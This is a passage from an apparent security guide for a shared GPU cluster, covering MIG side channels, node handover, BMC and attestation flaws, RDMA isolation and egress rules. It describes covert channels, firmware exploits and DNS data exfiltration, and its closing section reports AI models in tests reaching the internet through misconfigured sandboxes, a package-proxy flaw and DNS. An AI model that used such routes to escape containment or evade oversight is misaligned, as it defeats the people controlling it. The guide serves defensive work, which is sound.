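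NVIDIA is right that the side channel is coarse, since it reveals the length of a prompt but not its text. Its answer is less convincing for the covert channel, which can carry any data the sender can read. The point about NVLink also doesn't address the shared counters. Operators should therefore not rely on MIG to stop tenants from communicating on a GH200.

A full fix would give each partition its own counters and isolate its use of the driver. Virtual GPUs provide separate drivers, but NVIDIA doesn't support them on ARM, so tenants who share a GH200 through MIG have to run in containers on one kernel. The example cluster's minimum boundaries already rule out this arrangement for separate companies.

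### Leaks within a partition and between separate GPUs

Two papers from November 2026 help show where a boundary is useful. In *PolicySniff*, Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026) spied on an AI agent whose private instructions told it either to act immediately or to ask for approval first. An attacker might want to know this to pick agents that act without asking. The spy shared a MIG partition on an A100 with the agent and repeatedly timed a small program of its own. It identified which instruction the agent had with about 94% accuracy, without seeing the prompt or the answer.

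The attacker needs a lot of inside knowledge, including the two possible instructions and the order of the tasks. The attack also tripled the agent's typical response time, from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds, which an operator should notice. When Fu and colleagues ran the timing program in a different MIG partition, it detected nothing. MIG therefore blocked this channel between partitions, but it doesn't protect tenants who take turns within one partition.

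The team did pass data between A100 partitions another way, using the power sensor for the whole board. One program alternated between heavy work and idling in half-second steps, and a cooperating program in the next partition read the bits from the sensor. The channel is slow, at two bits per second, but it can send a 256-bit key in about two minutes. Operators should hide board power readings from tenants where their software allows it.

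Tenants can leak information through main memory even when they use separate GPUs. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, timed one GPU's reads from main memory while a language model ran on another GPU. When the model's GPU wrote to many different pages, the reads slowed down, and the length of the slowdown indicated the length of the model's answer. An attacker could sometimes tell whether the model had refused a request, because some models give short refusals.

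The attack worked end to end in six of nine attempts on the larger models, all of which kept part of their data in main memory. It found nothing on a typical production setup running the serving program vLLM. The leak almost disappeared when the GPUs used different memory controllers, the circuits that handle access to main memory. A neighbour on the same controller slowed the spy's reads by 336 nanoseconds, while a neighbour on the other controller slowed them by 0.3 nanoseconds.

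Turning off the IOMMU removed this leak as well, but that would be a bad trade. It would reopen the easier routes from GPU memory to root on the host in order to hide the length of some answers. Placing tenants on different memory controllers avoids the choice. (Neither measure stops prompts from leaking through shared caches in the serving software.)

### Rules by GPU model and tenant

The table adds limits for each GPU model to the minimum boundaries between tenants. Where the two differ, the stricter rule applies.

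| GPU | Who may share one GPU | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 and 3060 | Members of one tenant only | A virtual machine with the whole GPU, even for a single tenant, if any code is untrusted |
| Other cards with GDDR6 or GDDR6X, including A10, L4, L40 and AMD's | Colleagues with data of similar sensitivity | Review after each new attack |
| A100, A30, H100 and others with HBM | Colleagues through MIG; a MIG-backed virtual GPU for each if one must not see the other's data; separate companies only if both agree in writing | No time-slicing within a partition between different tenants |
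| GH200 | Colleagues with data of similar sensitivity, through MIG | No encryption keys or other short secrets in jobs on a shared module |

ECC and the IOMMU should be on wherever the hardware supports them. A team that wants to avoid ECC's slowdown on a workstation card can ask for an exception, but only if the organisation has checked all the code that runs on the card. Organisations that rent GPUs should ask whether ECC is on and whether they can change the setting.

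MIG is enough when it is acceptable for tenants to learn roughly what their neighbours are running and for how long. A tenant that holds short secrets and might run hostile code needs a whole GPU, preferably on a node without other tenants, because under MIG that code could send the secrets to a neighbour.

If the example cluster has H100s, these rules require few changes. Teams A and B can keep sharing GPUs through MIG, but they should not take turns within the same partition. The outside customer already has a node to itself.

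Team C needs more care because it shares a node with teams A and B. Many servers with eight GPUs have two processors, each with four GPUs and its own memory. The operator should give team C the four GPUs on one processor and take its virtual machine's memory from that processor too. This costs nothing and removes most of the leak that Song and colleagues found. Choosing four GPUs at random would probably leave team C sharing memory controllers with teams A and B.

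Suppose teams A and B also ask for a cheap server with four A6000 cards for notebooks. The operator can buy it, but should assign each card to a single team's virtual machine. Six researchers on the same project can still take turns on a card. If one of them installs a malicious package, it may reach the other five researchers' work on that card, but should not reach the host or the other team.

### Draft policy clauses and test

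The platform team keeps ECC and the IOMMU enabled wherever the hardware supports them. Two tenants may not use the same GPU if researchers have shown a memory corruption attack on that GPU model. Untrusted code may use such a GPU only from a virtual machine that has the whole GPU to itself.

> The asset register lists the memory type of each GPU model and who may share it. The security lead reviews these entries every six months, and within five working days of a new attack or security notice that affects a GPU model in the cluster.

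To test the first clause, an assessor collects the model and current ECC setting of every GPU, and the IOMMU setting of every host. A GPU with ECC off fails unless it has a current exception. A host fails if its IOMMU is off or lets devices skip address translation. If the cluster has any A6000s, the assessor then submits jobs from two tenants to run on the same one, and the scheduler should reject that placement.

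A tenant with administrator rights in its virtual machine may be able to turn ECC off, and the setting survives a restart. The assessor should turn ECC off in a test machine, return the GPU and check that the platform team's handover procedure turns ECC back on before the next tenant gets the GPU.

For the second clause, the assessor picks a recent notice, such as NVIDIA's from August 2026, and asks for the dated review that followed. The review should name the affected GPUs in the cluster or state that there are none. The memory type listed in the register should match the manufacturer's specifications. On each node with two tenants, the assessor checks that each tenant's GPUs and memory belong to a different processor.

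## Preparing and handing over nodes: firmware, wiping and attestation

Separate GPUs and nodes keep tenants apart only until a node is reassigned. Suppose the outside customer ends its contract and the organisation wants to serve its own models from the customer's old node. The chips, disks and firmware are the same ones the customer used, so the customer's data could leak to the next user, and anything harmful the customer left behind could reach the organisation's weights. The platform team needs a fixed procedure for returning the node to a known state.

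### The handover in order

| Step | What it defends against | How a failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Drain: stop new jobs and let current work end | Lost work; old programs that keep running beside the new tenant | A process still holds a GPU |
| 2. Revoke the tenant's logins, tokens and storage access, and the node's own cluster identity | Copied credentials that outlive the contract | An old token still opens something |
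| 3. Clear GPU memory and local disks | The next tenant reading the last one's data | A reset error in the system log; old data on the node |
| 4. Check the firmware of every device against the asset register | Malicious code that survives a new operating system | An unknown version or fingerprint; an unfamiliar BMC account |
| 5. Reinstall the operating system from a signed image | Backdoors in the host's software | The node starts from an old disk or an unsigned image |
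| 6. Attest: check signed evidence of what the node started | Tampering that steps 4 and 5 missed | A measurement that is not on the approved list, or no answer |
| 7. Test the clearing, the settings and the hardware | Incomplete wiping, ECC or the IOMMU left off, damaged GPUs | A planted marker turns up, or a short job fails |
| 8. Release the node and file the record | Uncleaned nodes that return to service by mistake | A node in use without a complete record |

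The team revokes credentials before wiping disks because the tenant may have copied a storage token elsewhere, and wiping the disk would not invalidate that copy. It checks firmware before installing the operating system because malicious firmware can alter whatever is installed above it. If the firmware check finds a problem, the team should also repeat step 3, since bad firmware could have falsely reported that the first wipe succeeded.

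Disks can take the longest to wipe. Overwriting 30 terabytes of flash storage at 5 gigabytes per second takes 100 minutes, and may miss spare blocks that the drive hides from the operating system. Drives that encrypt everything they store can destroy the key instead, which takes seconds.

A three-hour handover takes up 24 GPU-hours on an eight-GPU node. The example cluster has a spare node, so operators aren't tempted to rush. The next tenant starts on the spare, which is already clean, and the old node becomes the spare after it passes every step.

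Teams A and B don't need the full procedure each time a GPU passes between them, because they already accept sharing an operating system. Clearing the GPU is enough, and the scheduler can run a script to do this at the end of each job. If the two teams hold partitions of one GPU, the script should overwrite only the memory of the partition the job used, since resetting the whole GPU would stop the other team's work.

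### What stays behind in a GPU

Linux erases a page of main memory before another program receives it. According to *Security Risks Due to Data Persistence in Cloud FPGA Platforms* (2024), GPU software often doesn't do the same for GPU memory. The paper cites attacks that recovered parts of web pages from GPUs after the user had logged out. *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (2024), which covers the supercomputers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, explains that this happens because a GPU can't detect that the scheduler has assigned it to someone else. The laboratory clears its GPUs with a script after every job.

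Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes a leak from local memory, the small, fast memory that GPU programs use for intermediate results. On some GPUs, a program could read what the previous program had left there. An AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT leaked about 5.5 megabytes each time it ran a piece of work, or about 181 megabytes over one query to a 7-billion-parameter language model. That was enough to reconstruct the model's answer with high precision.

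CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, lists AMD, Apple and Qualcomm as affected and says tests did not show the leak on NVIDIA devices. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-4969* (2024) also lists AMD's MI300X and MI300A data-centre GPUs, so the flaw is not limited to consumer cards.

In the LeftoverLocals attack, a spy program shares the GPU with its victim and reads data left in on-chip memory between the victim's turns, so wiping the GPU at handover would not stop it. The attack also shows that overwriting a GPU's main memory isn't a complete wipe. According to NVIDIA's account of the H100 in ACM Queue, the full reset needed to switch confidential computing on or off also scrubs memory and resets registers and on-chip memory before the next tenant gets the GPU.

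Resets can fail without stopping the handover script. CloudRift, a GPU cloud, published a system log in which the host timed out waiting for a GPU and then logged "performing function level reset anyway". The script should search for such messages and hold the node back if it finds one. AMD's *GPU reset behavior on XGMI systems* warns that resetting one GPU can affect others on AMD Instinct systems with linked GPUs. Before resetting only some of a node's GPUs, a team therefore has to check who is using the rest.

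Prompts can also remain outside GPU memory. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) recovered users' prompts from the main memory of running model servers after the servers had answered. The software had made several plain-text copies of each prompt, and cleaning routines removed many but not all of them. The study covered consumer software, but production servers also handle prompts in main memory, so the team should end every serving process, not just unload the model.

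A running operating system can't wipe the memory it occupies. Amodo's *Memory Wipes* recommends starting a minimal system that contains only what the wipe needs, clearing everything at once, and then installing the full system. Wiping devices one at a time would let hostile software move data to a device the team had already wiped.

Ibrahim and colleagues also put a fresh random identifier in each prompt and searched for it later, so that a match could not plausibly be a coincidence. This method works well as a handover test. The platform team can write such markers to GPU memory and local disks before step 3 and look for them in step 7. A clean result is good evidence but not proof, because the search program can read only the memory that the driver gives it.

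### Firmware and the computer inside the server

Reinstalling the operating system does not change the BMC's firmware. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* describes the company's 2019 Cloudborne demonstration, in which malicious BMC firmware remained on a rented bare-metal server after it passed to the next customer.

The best-documented recent flaw is CVE-2024-54085, which affects MegaRAC, BMC software from AMI that several server makers use. An attacker could alter a header in a web request so that the request appeared to come from the server that the BMC manages. The BMC then granted full administrator access without a password. According to Eclypsium, an intruder could then, for example, replace firmware, restart the server endlessly or raise the voltage until the hardware fails.

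The Hacker News (2025) named HPE's Cray XD670, a GPU server, among the affected machines. AMI released its fix on 11 March 2025, when no attacks were known. On 25 June, the flaw became the first BMC flaw on CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* lists 16 July as the deadline for action. Installing the fix requires downtime, so an operator who waited for a long training run to end could easily have missed that date.

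Other cases have followed on GPU hardware:

- heise online's *Attackers can embed backdoors on servers with Supermicro boards* describes two flaws that let attackers install malicious BMC firmware despite the checks meant to stop it. One of them existed because an earlier fix was incomplete.
- Mondoo's *CVE-2025-23337* covers NVIDIA's GB200, GB300 and B300 systems, where an administrator of the BMC could also take over the separate controller on the GPU board.
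- At the DEF CON conference in August 2026, the researcher HD Moore presented 123 flaws in management controllers from eight vendors. One is in OpenBMC, shared code that NVIDIA's BlueField network cards and Supermicro's newest servers use. Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* reports that the share of BMCs on internal networks that an attacker could enter without cracking a password rose from about 12% to one in three.

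BMCs that use the IPMI 2.0 management protocol will send a hash computed from an account's password to anyone who requests it, and an attacker can then test guesses against the hash offline. The security company Lava found 36,872 BMCs on the public internet, 24,650 of which sent these hashes, according to The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026). The weakness is in the protocol and has no patch.

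Supermicro gives each server its own factory password of ten capital letters. That allows about 141 trillion combinations, which eight GPUs could try in roughly an hour. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports that Lava recovered two such passwords at an American bare-metal GPU provider. The same eight GPUs would take more than 300 trillion hours to try every 16-character password of mixed letters and digits.

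The most important setting for handovers is KCS, a channel that lets the host's operating system talk to its own BMC without a separate login. A bare-metal tenant has administrator rights on the host, so leaving KCS on may give that tenant control of the BMC. The team should turn KCS off before a tenant receives the node, turn IPMI off where the newer Redfish standard can replace it, and set a new random BMC password at every handover. BMCs should also be on a separate network. The customer in the example has less opportunity to tamper because it works inside a virtual machine.

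Comparing version numbers in step 4 catches outdated firmware and honest mistakes. It won't reliably catch an implant, because malicious firmware can report whatever version the team expects. After a bare-metal tenancy, the team should rewrite the firmware from a trusted copy even if the version looks right, and check its fingerprint using evidence from a separate chip.

### Secure boot and attestation

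With secure boot, each piece of startup software checks the signature on the next piece before running it. The check does not help if an attacker has stolen a signing key or the signed software is an old version with a known flaw.

In measured boot, each stage computes a fingerprint of the next and stores it in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip on the server. In remote attestation, a service on another machine sends the TPM a fresh random number. The TPM signs the fingerprints together with that number and returns them. The random number stops an attacker from replaying an old valid response. The service then compares the fingerprints with an approved list.

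NVIDIA recommends this for every processor in the data centre that runs an operating system, including BMCs and DPUs (programmable network cards). The approved list needs an update with every new kernel or firmware version. If the list is out of date, healthy nodes fail the check, and staff get used to overriding it.

### GPU confidential computing, step by step

Attestation shows what a node started. On a rented node, the provider still runs the hypervisor and could later read the tenant's memory, including the decrypted weights. Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how it works on NVIDIA's H100:

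1. The main processor starts a virtual machine and encrypts its memory with a key that the hypervisor and administrators can't read. Intel calls its version TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP.
2. The driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive separate keys from it for different kinds of traffic. The virtual machine encrypts its data and puts it in a staging buffer in ordinary memory. The GPU fetches the data and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory, which a hardware firewall closes to the host.
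3. The GPU signs an attestation report with a key that depends on a secret fused into the chip and on the firmware it is running. A verifier inside the virtual machine checks the chain of certificates behind that key, asks NVIDIA's online service whether any have been revoked, and compares the report's 64 measurement records with NVIDIA's reference values.
4. If the processor's own report and the GPU's report both pass, a key service under the tenant's control sends the key that decrypts the weights. The service has to run outside the node, or whoever controls the node could simply skip the check.

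The revocation check has to reach NVIDIA's services, so a cluster that restricts outbound traffic must allow that connection. NVIDIA warns administrators not to clear the "ready" setting after attestation, because doing so prevents the driver from loading until someone resets the whole virtual machine.

Google Cloud offers confidential nodes with H100 and RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs, according to *Securing AI at Enterprise Scale* (Messenger and Kularathna, 2026). Lenovo Press describes two modes for such systems. One gives each confidential virtual machine a single GPU, and the other, called Protected PCIe, gives all the GPUs to one virtual machine. The example organisation's model does not fit in the 80 gigabytes of a single H100, so the organisation would need Protected PCIe or a compressed model. In Protected PCIe mode, the GPUs exchange data over NVLink without encryption, for speed.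 Gu and colleagues expected NVLink encryption to arrive with the Blackwell generation.

The slowdown depends on how much data crosses between the main processor and the GPU. If one processor core encrypts 5 gigabytes per second, loading the model takes 28 seconds, compared with about 3 over an unencrypted link of 50 gigabytes per second. Prompts and answers are much smaller than the model, so a serving node should lose little speed once the model is loaded. A training run across 56 nodes would probably lose far more, because network cards can't read the GPUs' protected memory directly. The team should measure its own workload before committing to either.

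Newer hardware is supposed to remove the staging buffer by letting the GPU reach the virtual machine's private memory over an encrypted link. Linux added initial support for this in version 6.19, in February 2026. Gu and colleagues note that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs still relied on the staging buffer under NVIDIA's 590 driver.

### Weak points in NVIDIA's design

Gu and colleagues found that the staging buffer exposes metadata, such as which commands are waiting and in what order, although they did not break the encryption or recover a user's data. A malicious host could watch this activity and might make the GPU repeat or skip commands. The duration of large transfers also reveals something about their size.

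Researchers found that when a confidential virtual machine frees GPU memory, the driver sends signed commands to overwrite it. The host can't alter those commands, but it can tamper with the signal that reports the overwrite as finished. The researchers also read the H100's control registers about 4 million times from the host. With confidential computing on, 1,042 of the reads still returned values, and NVIDIA has not publicly explained what those registers do. The researchers could not test the closed parts of NVIDIA's CUDA software, which handle the model weights.

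Attackers can also reach the GPU through the virtual machine, because anyone who breaks into the virtual machine controls the GPU too. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen works on flaws in Intel's and AMD's versions of the virtual machine, including a 2026 attack that leaks data from Intel's version through performance counters. Fixing such flaws requires firmware and microcode updates, so attestation is useful only if operators promptly remove old firmware and microcode from the approved list.

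### TEE.fail and attackers at the rack

In 2025, researchers attacked the protection from outside the chip. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the device they built, which sits between a memory module and the motherboard and records the traffic between them. It cost less than $1,000 with second-hand parts, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for such equipment.

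The device captures only encrypted data, but the processors always encrypt a given value at a given address the same way, so the team could build a dictionary of encrypted values. When Intel's software signs an attestation report, it looks up entries in a table, and each lookup depends on a few bits of the secret key. The team recovered the key from a single signature by matching the encrypted lookups to the dictionary.

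With that key, Chuang and colleagues could sign a report for a protected virtual machine that did not exist. They presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own and ran unprotected GPU workloads while passing every check. The GPU's report was genuine, but the processor's report, which should have shown that the GPU belonged to a protected machine, was forged.

Schneier (2025) points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attacker also needs control of the host's operating system kernel, which whoever operates the server already has. With that control, the attack takes about three minutes. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix because its design doesn't cover physical attacks. Intel (2025) takes the same position. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change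 the memory encryption of existing processors with an update.

They suggest releasing secrets only to specific processors in places known to be secure. The example organisation can do this with little effort by listing its own nodes' processors in the key service. A key stolen from a server elsewhere would then be useless, though one stolen from a listed server would still work.

### What attestation removes and what it leaves

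| Threat | Effect of attestation |
|---|---|
| Altered or outdated firmware on a measured device | Removed, if the approved list is current |
| A counterfeit or revoked GPU | Removed |
| A hypervisor or remote administrator who reads the tenant's memory | Largely removed, but only with confidential computing |
| Malicious BMC firmware | Remains unless the BMC has its own measured boot; the GPU's report does not cover it |
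| A flaw in approved software, or a break-in after startup | Remains |
| Data from the previous tenant | Remains; clearing has to deal with it |
| Someone with physical access to the server | Remains on current processors |
| A host that shuts the tenant down | Remains |

If the example organisation rents its nodes, confidential computing is worth testing on the four that serve its models. It is the only measure here that would protect the weights from a compromised hypervisor, though the organisation would still have to trust the provider's technicians and physical security. If it owns the cluster, strong BMC passwords and firmware checks should come first because they cost less and address attacks that criminals already use.

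### Draft policy clauses and test

Before a node passes between tenants who must not see one another's data, the platform team completes every step of the handover procedure. It records each result against the serial numbers of the node's GPUs and disks. A node that fails a step stays out of service.

A node receives keys to the organisation's weights only after a service outside the node has checked its signed boot measurements against the approved list. Every BMC has its own random password, which the platform team changes at each handover.

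To test the first clause, an assessor poses as a departing tenant on the spare node. The assessor writes random markers to GPU memory and the local disk, keeps a copy of a storage token, and adds an account to the BMC. The platform team then runs its normal handover without knowing what to look for. The handover fails if any marker survives, the token still works, the extra account remains, or the record is missing an entry.

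For the second clause, the assessor starts a node with secure boot off, restarts it with a firmware version that the team has removed from the approved list, and then sends the key service a valid report from the day before. The service should withhold the key all three times. The assessor also tries the previous BMC password and the one on the server's factory label, and neither should work.

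## Separating networks and limiting what jobs can reach

A node that passes every handover check can still reach storage servers, other nodes and perhaps the internet as soon as a job starts on it. The organisation therefore has to decide which connections each job needs and block the rest.

### Which machines may talk to each other

Guo and colleagues strongly recommend building several physical networks instead of one. Each is private, has its own address range and connects only the machines that need it. If one fails, administrators can use another to find out why. AWS's *Infrastructure protection* gives similar advice for clusters rented from Amazon.

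| Network | Machines on it in the example cluster | Traffic to allow |
|---|---|---|
| User access | Access zone, all 64 nodes | Users to the access zone; login nodes and notebook pages to nodes where that user has a job; the model gateway to the 4 serving nodes |
| Cluster services | Scheduler, log, time and name servers, all 64 nodes | Nodes to these services, and the scheduler to nodes |
| Hardware management | BMCs, switch administration | Administrators only |
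| Storage | Storage servers, transfer servers, all 64 nodes | Nodes and transfer servers to storage servers, never node to node |
| Compute fabric | 56 training nodes | Training nodes to one another |

The table lists two management networks where Guo and colleagues describe one, because every node has to reach the scheduler but no node needs to reach a BMC. BMCs also have too many known flaws to leave within a job's reach. Administrators enter both networks through a bastion host, a hardened server that is the only way in.

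The training node is the weak point because it has ports on four of these networks, and anyone with root access to it can use it as a bridge between them. The operator should put the filters in the switches, because an intruder with root can turn off the node's own firewall. A switch rule that lets storage ports reach only storage servers stops a compromised node from attacking other nodes over that network, but doesn't stop it from misusing the storage.

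The servers that move large datasets in and out are another exception to ordinary practice. According to Guo and colleagues, operators often place them outside the main firewall because the firewall would slow the transfers. Since no firewall inspects this traffic, the operator should allow only a short list of outside addresses to connect.

### Why host firewalls and logs miss RDMA

An RDMA transfer between two nodes works roughly as follows:

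1. A program asks its node's kernel to register a block of memory with the network card and to set up a queue pair, which is the card's record of a connection.
2. The card issues a key for that memory, called an rkey. The program sends the key and the memory address to its partner on the other node.
3. The partner writes a request directly to its own network card, without going through the kernel.
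4. The request crosses the fabric. The card at the other end checks the key, then reads or writes the memory.

The kernel helps set up an RDMA connection but doesn't handle the packets that carry the data. A Linux firewall filters only packets that pass through the kernel, so it can't filter these. The operating system can log that a program created a queue pair, but not what the program then transferred. Counters on the switches and network cards show how much data moved, so monitoring has to start with them.

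Anyone holding an rkey can use it to access the memory it covers, because the card doesn't check who is using the key. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) describes how a leaked key, or a registered block larger than it needs to be, can let one tenant read or corrupt another's data without any software detecting it. Short-lived keys and small blocks reduce the risk, but the tenant's own program usually sets the key lifetime and block size. The operator can't count on every tenant to choose well, so it has to keep tenants from reaching each other's cards.

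### Partitioning the fabric

| Method | What it trusts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| InfiniBand partition keys | The subnet manager, card firmware and switches | All ports stay in the default partition, or nobody has set a management key |
| Virtual networks on Ethernet | The switch configuration | A switch accepts whatever network number a node writes on its packets, or someone adds a route between two networks |
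| NVLink domains | The software that sets the domains, and the scheduler | Nobody sets them, or the scheduler works from wrong labels |
| Rules on the network card | The card's firmware and its administrators | Root on the node can change the card's settings |

On InfiniBand, a program called the subnet manager gives each port a list of partition keys. Every packet carries one of these keys, and the receiving card drops packets whose key isn't on its list. Switches can make the same check, and operators should turn it on. A port can be a full or limited member of a partition, and limited members can communicate only with full members. For shared storage, the servers can be full members and the tenants limited members.

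A partition key is a label that crosses the network unencrypted, and it protects tenants only as long as they can't edit the partition lists. The management key is meant to prevent such edits, because a port that has one rejects changes from anyone who doesn't know it. Some subnet managers leave the management key at zero by default, which disables the check. Someone with root on one node could then move ports between partitions, so the operator should set the key before relying on partitions.

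RDMA over Ethernet normally travels in ordinary IP packets. Switches can therefore filter it by address even though the host firewall can't, but a misconfigured route can also carry it out of the cluster. The switch should assign each port to a VLAN itself and ignore any VLAN ID the node supplies.

The switches in Slingshot, HPE's supercomputer network, enforce virtual networks for RDMA. The older access checks on Slingshot nodes were not designed for containers. *Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap* (2025) extends these checks to containers and connects them to Kubernetes, so that a container can receive access to one virtual network.

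NVLink needs its own partitions because traffic between GPUs in a node never reaches a network switch, where the operator could filter it. Red Hat recommends grouping the GPUs into domains that match the tenants. The scheduler also needs accurate labels to assign jobs to the right domains. Suppose team C has GPUs 4 to 7 on the shared node, and a wrong label leads the scheduler to give GPU 5 to team A. Team A's job would then be inside team C's domain, even though the partition was working as configured. Red Hat warns that labels tend to become inconsistent as a cluster grows, so a script should regularly compare them with the hardware.

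Rules on the network card are useful when tenants control their own operating system. A DPU, a programmable network card with its own processor, can apply the operator's rules even if the tenant has root on the node. NVIDIA recommends a DPU or a hardened hypervisor where tenants share a node, but provides its full network isolation design only on request. A customer renting a cluster should ask the provider which of these methods it uses and who can change the settings.

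### Partitions don't prevent overload

Tenants in separate partitions can still interfere with each other if they share a network card. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MTRDMA*, reproduced an attack that fills the small, fast memory where a card keeps its connection records. One tenant was sending data at 91.5 gigabits per second over four connections when a second tenant opened 100 connections and sent tiny messages on each. This pushed the first tenant's records out of that memory and cut its speed to 3.3 gigabits per second, although the link was well under half full.

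Software that shares bandwidth fairly did little to help, because the harm comes from the number of connections. Splitting the network card into virtual cards (SR-IOV) doesn't divide this memory either. Wang and colleagues built a quota system that checks each new connection before the card creates it, and cut the loss in a similar test from 94.5% to 0.08%. They describe it as a way to contain resource use, not as a security boundary, because part of it runs inside the tenant's own program. It also doesn't cover virtual machines that control a network card directly.

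The example organisation can mostly avoid the problem because only one tenant uses the compute fabric and the 8 shared nodes are not connected to it. Storage is the remaining risk, because team C shares a node with teams A and B, and both virtual machines may use the same storage card.

The simplest solution is to run storage traffic over TCP, the ordinary internet protocol, and route it through the hypervisor. Host firewalls, logs and standard encryption then work again. Bångsbo, Hersi and colleagues (2026), in *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers*, measured 21.6 gigabits per second for TCP and 37.2 for RDMA on the same 40-gigabit cards. At those speeds, loading the 140-gigabyte model takes 52 seconds over TCP and 30 over RDMA.

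TCP may even be fast enough for the training nodes. If 56 nodes each write an equal share of a one-terabyte checkpoint at 21.6 gigabits per second, they finish in about 7 seconds, provided the storage servers can keep up. Encryption would add to that time. A cluster that trains on video might need RDMA for storage, because it reads far more data.

### What it costs to encrypt the fabric

RDMA has no built-in encryption, so anyone who taps a fabric cable can read the data and the rkeys. Bångsbo and colleagues tried encrypting the traffic in a programmable switch, which would protect many servers without new network cards. The encrypted traffic ran at 1.9 gigabits per second, about a twentieth of the unencrypted speed.

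That figure is due more to the switch than to encryption itself. The switch has no encryption hardware, so each 16-byte block has to pass through it ten times. The design also uses a simple encryption mode that turns identical blocks into identical ciphertext, which reveals patterns, and it does not protect against altered or replayed packets. With 256-byte payloads, the switch lost 18% of packets even at very low speeds. Encrypting in such a switch is not realistic for a GPU cluster.

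Encryption on the network card is more promising. An earlier research design, sRDMA, adds encryption and proof of the sender's identity to the protocol, and Bångsbo and colleagues say this kind of card-based approach offers high speed and low delay. They also say that high-end cards with native encryption are expensive and tie the buyer to one vendor. None of these results shows the slowdown for a training run across hundreds of GPUs. The organisation should ask card vendors for a trial on its own workload before its exception to SC-8(1) expires.

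### Rules for traffic leaving the cluster

Under a deny-by-default rule for egress (traffic leaving the cluster), compute nodes have no route to the internet, and each exception specifies a destination, the jobs that may use it, an owner and an expiry date. Jobs reach these destinations through a proxy, a server that makes the connection for them and can check the site's name. Guo and colleagues mention network address translation as an alternative, but by itself it lets a job connect to any destination. They also warn that both kinds of gateway are themselves security risks.

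| Job | Outside destinations |
|---|---|
| The 70-billion-parameter training run | None |
| Serving | None, except NVIDIA's certificate checks if the nodes use confidential computing |
| Teams A, B and C | None; they use the internal mirror and the transfer servers |
| Outside customer | Its own storage and package source, through a separate proxy and public address |
| Any job in which a model can run code or use tools | None |

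Because the customer has its own public address, complaints about its traffic can be traced to that customer, and outside sites can block it without blocking everyone else.

A named destination is only as safe as the people who can use it. If the list includes a public site where anyone can open an account, a malicious job can upload stolen files to the attacker's account there. The proxy should allow a specific account or folder where it can, and the organisation should copy the material inside where it can't. (Limits on the volume of outbound traffic offer further protection for the weights.)

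Cloud metadata addresses need their own rule. Most cloud providers answer requests at 169.254.169.254 from any program on a virtual machine, and the answer can include temporary credentials for the provider's storage and other services. The request never crosses the cluster's outer firewall, so the operator has to block it on the node or in the hypervisor, for both IPv4 and IPv6. Some managed Kubernetes services use the same address to give each job a limited identity. Blocking it there would break those jobs, so the operator should instead check that the credentials it returns belong to the job, not the node.

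Kubernetes network rules for containers have no effect unless the cluster's network software supports them, and a container that uses the host's network directly can usually bypass them. The edge firewall should therefore enforce the same list.

### Counting the running model as a source of traffic

Egress rules traditionally deal with programs whose destinations a person chose, whether a researcher or an intruder. A model that can run code or use tools chooses destinations while the job runs, so nobody can find them in the job script beforehand. GitLab (2026), a maker of software development tools, points out that any system that executes code behind a list of allowed sites has the same exposure, and that most of these lists were built to stop data from leaving. The lists also have to withstand a program that tries many routes out.

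Network limits matter much more for some jobs than others. A model training on a fixed collection of text opens no connections of its own. The risk arises in later training and testing, when the software around the model runs code or commands the model has written. The job record should indicate whether a job can do this, so that the stricter network rules apply automatically.

Such rules failed in several cases in 2026. In September, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that its models had entered outside organisations' systems during four sets of security tests. The instructions for each test said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open in the test environment, which belonged to an outside testing company, Irregular. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked as intended.

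One of the four occurred in January 2026, but Anthropic identified it only in August, while assembling test records for outside investigators. An alert on any outbound connection from a network that should have none would probably have revealed the fault much sooner. The organisation should also require contractors who test its models to follow the same network rules and prove that they do. Anthropic has since restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

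In July, models in a closed test environment at OpenAI reached the internet through a package proxy that was meant to make direct access unnecessary. Fortune (2026) identifies the proxy as JFrog's Artifactory, which had a then-unknown flaw that JFrog has since fixed. An internal mirror is therefore part of the cluster's boundary and needs the same care as a firewall.

The next gap was in DNS, the system that translates site names into addresses. A DNS server that can't answer a query normally forwards it to others on the internet, and the query eventually reaches a server run by the name's owner. Even if every direct connection is blocked, a job can hide data in the name it looks up, and one query can hold a 256-bit key. The job can also receive data in the answer.

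On 20 September, a research model at OpenAI gained limited internet access this way because someone had misconfigured the DNS service. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reports that monitoring detected the access within 15 minutes, but the automatic stop failed and staff ended the job about two and a half hours later. OpenAI now allows DNS queries only for approved domains and record types, and blocks the rest at two independent layers.

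OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists restricted execution environments, virtual machines, and network and cloud perimeters that cut off the whole cluster. For browsing tasks, the models use stored web pages, which Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes as an "offline world".

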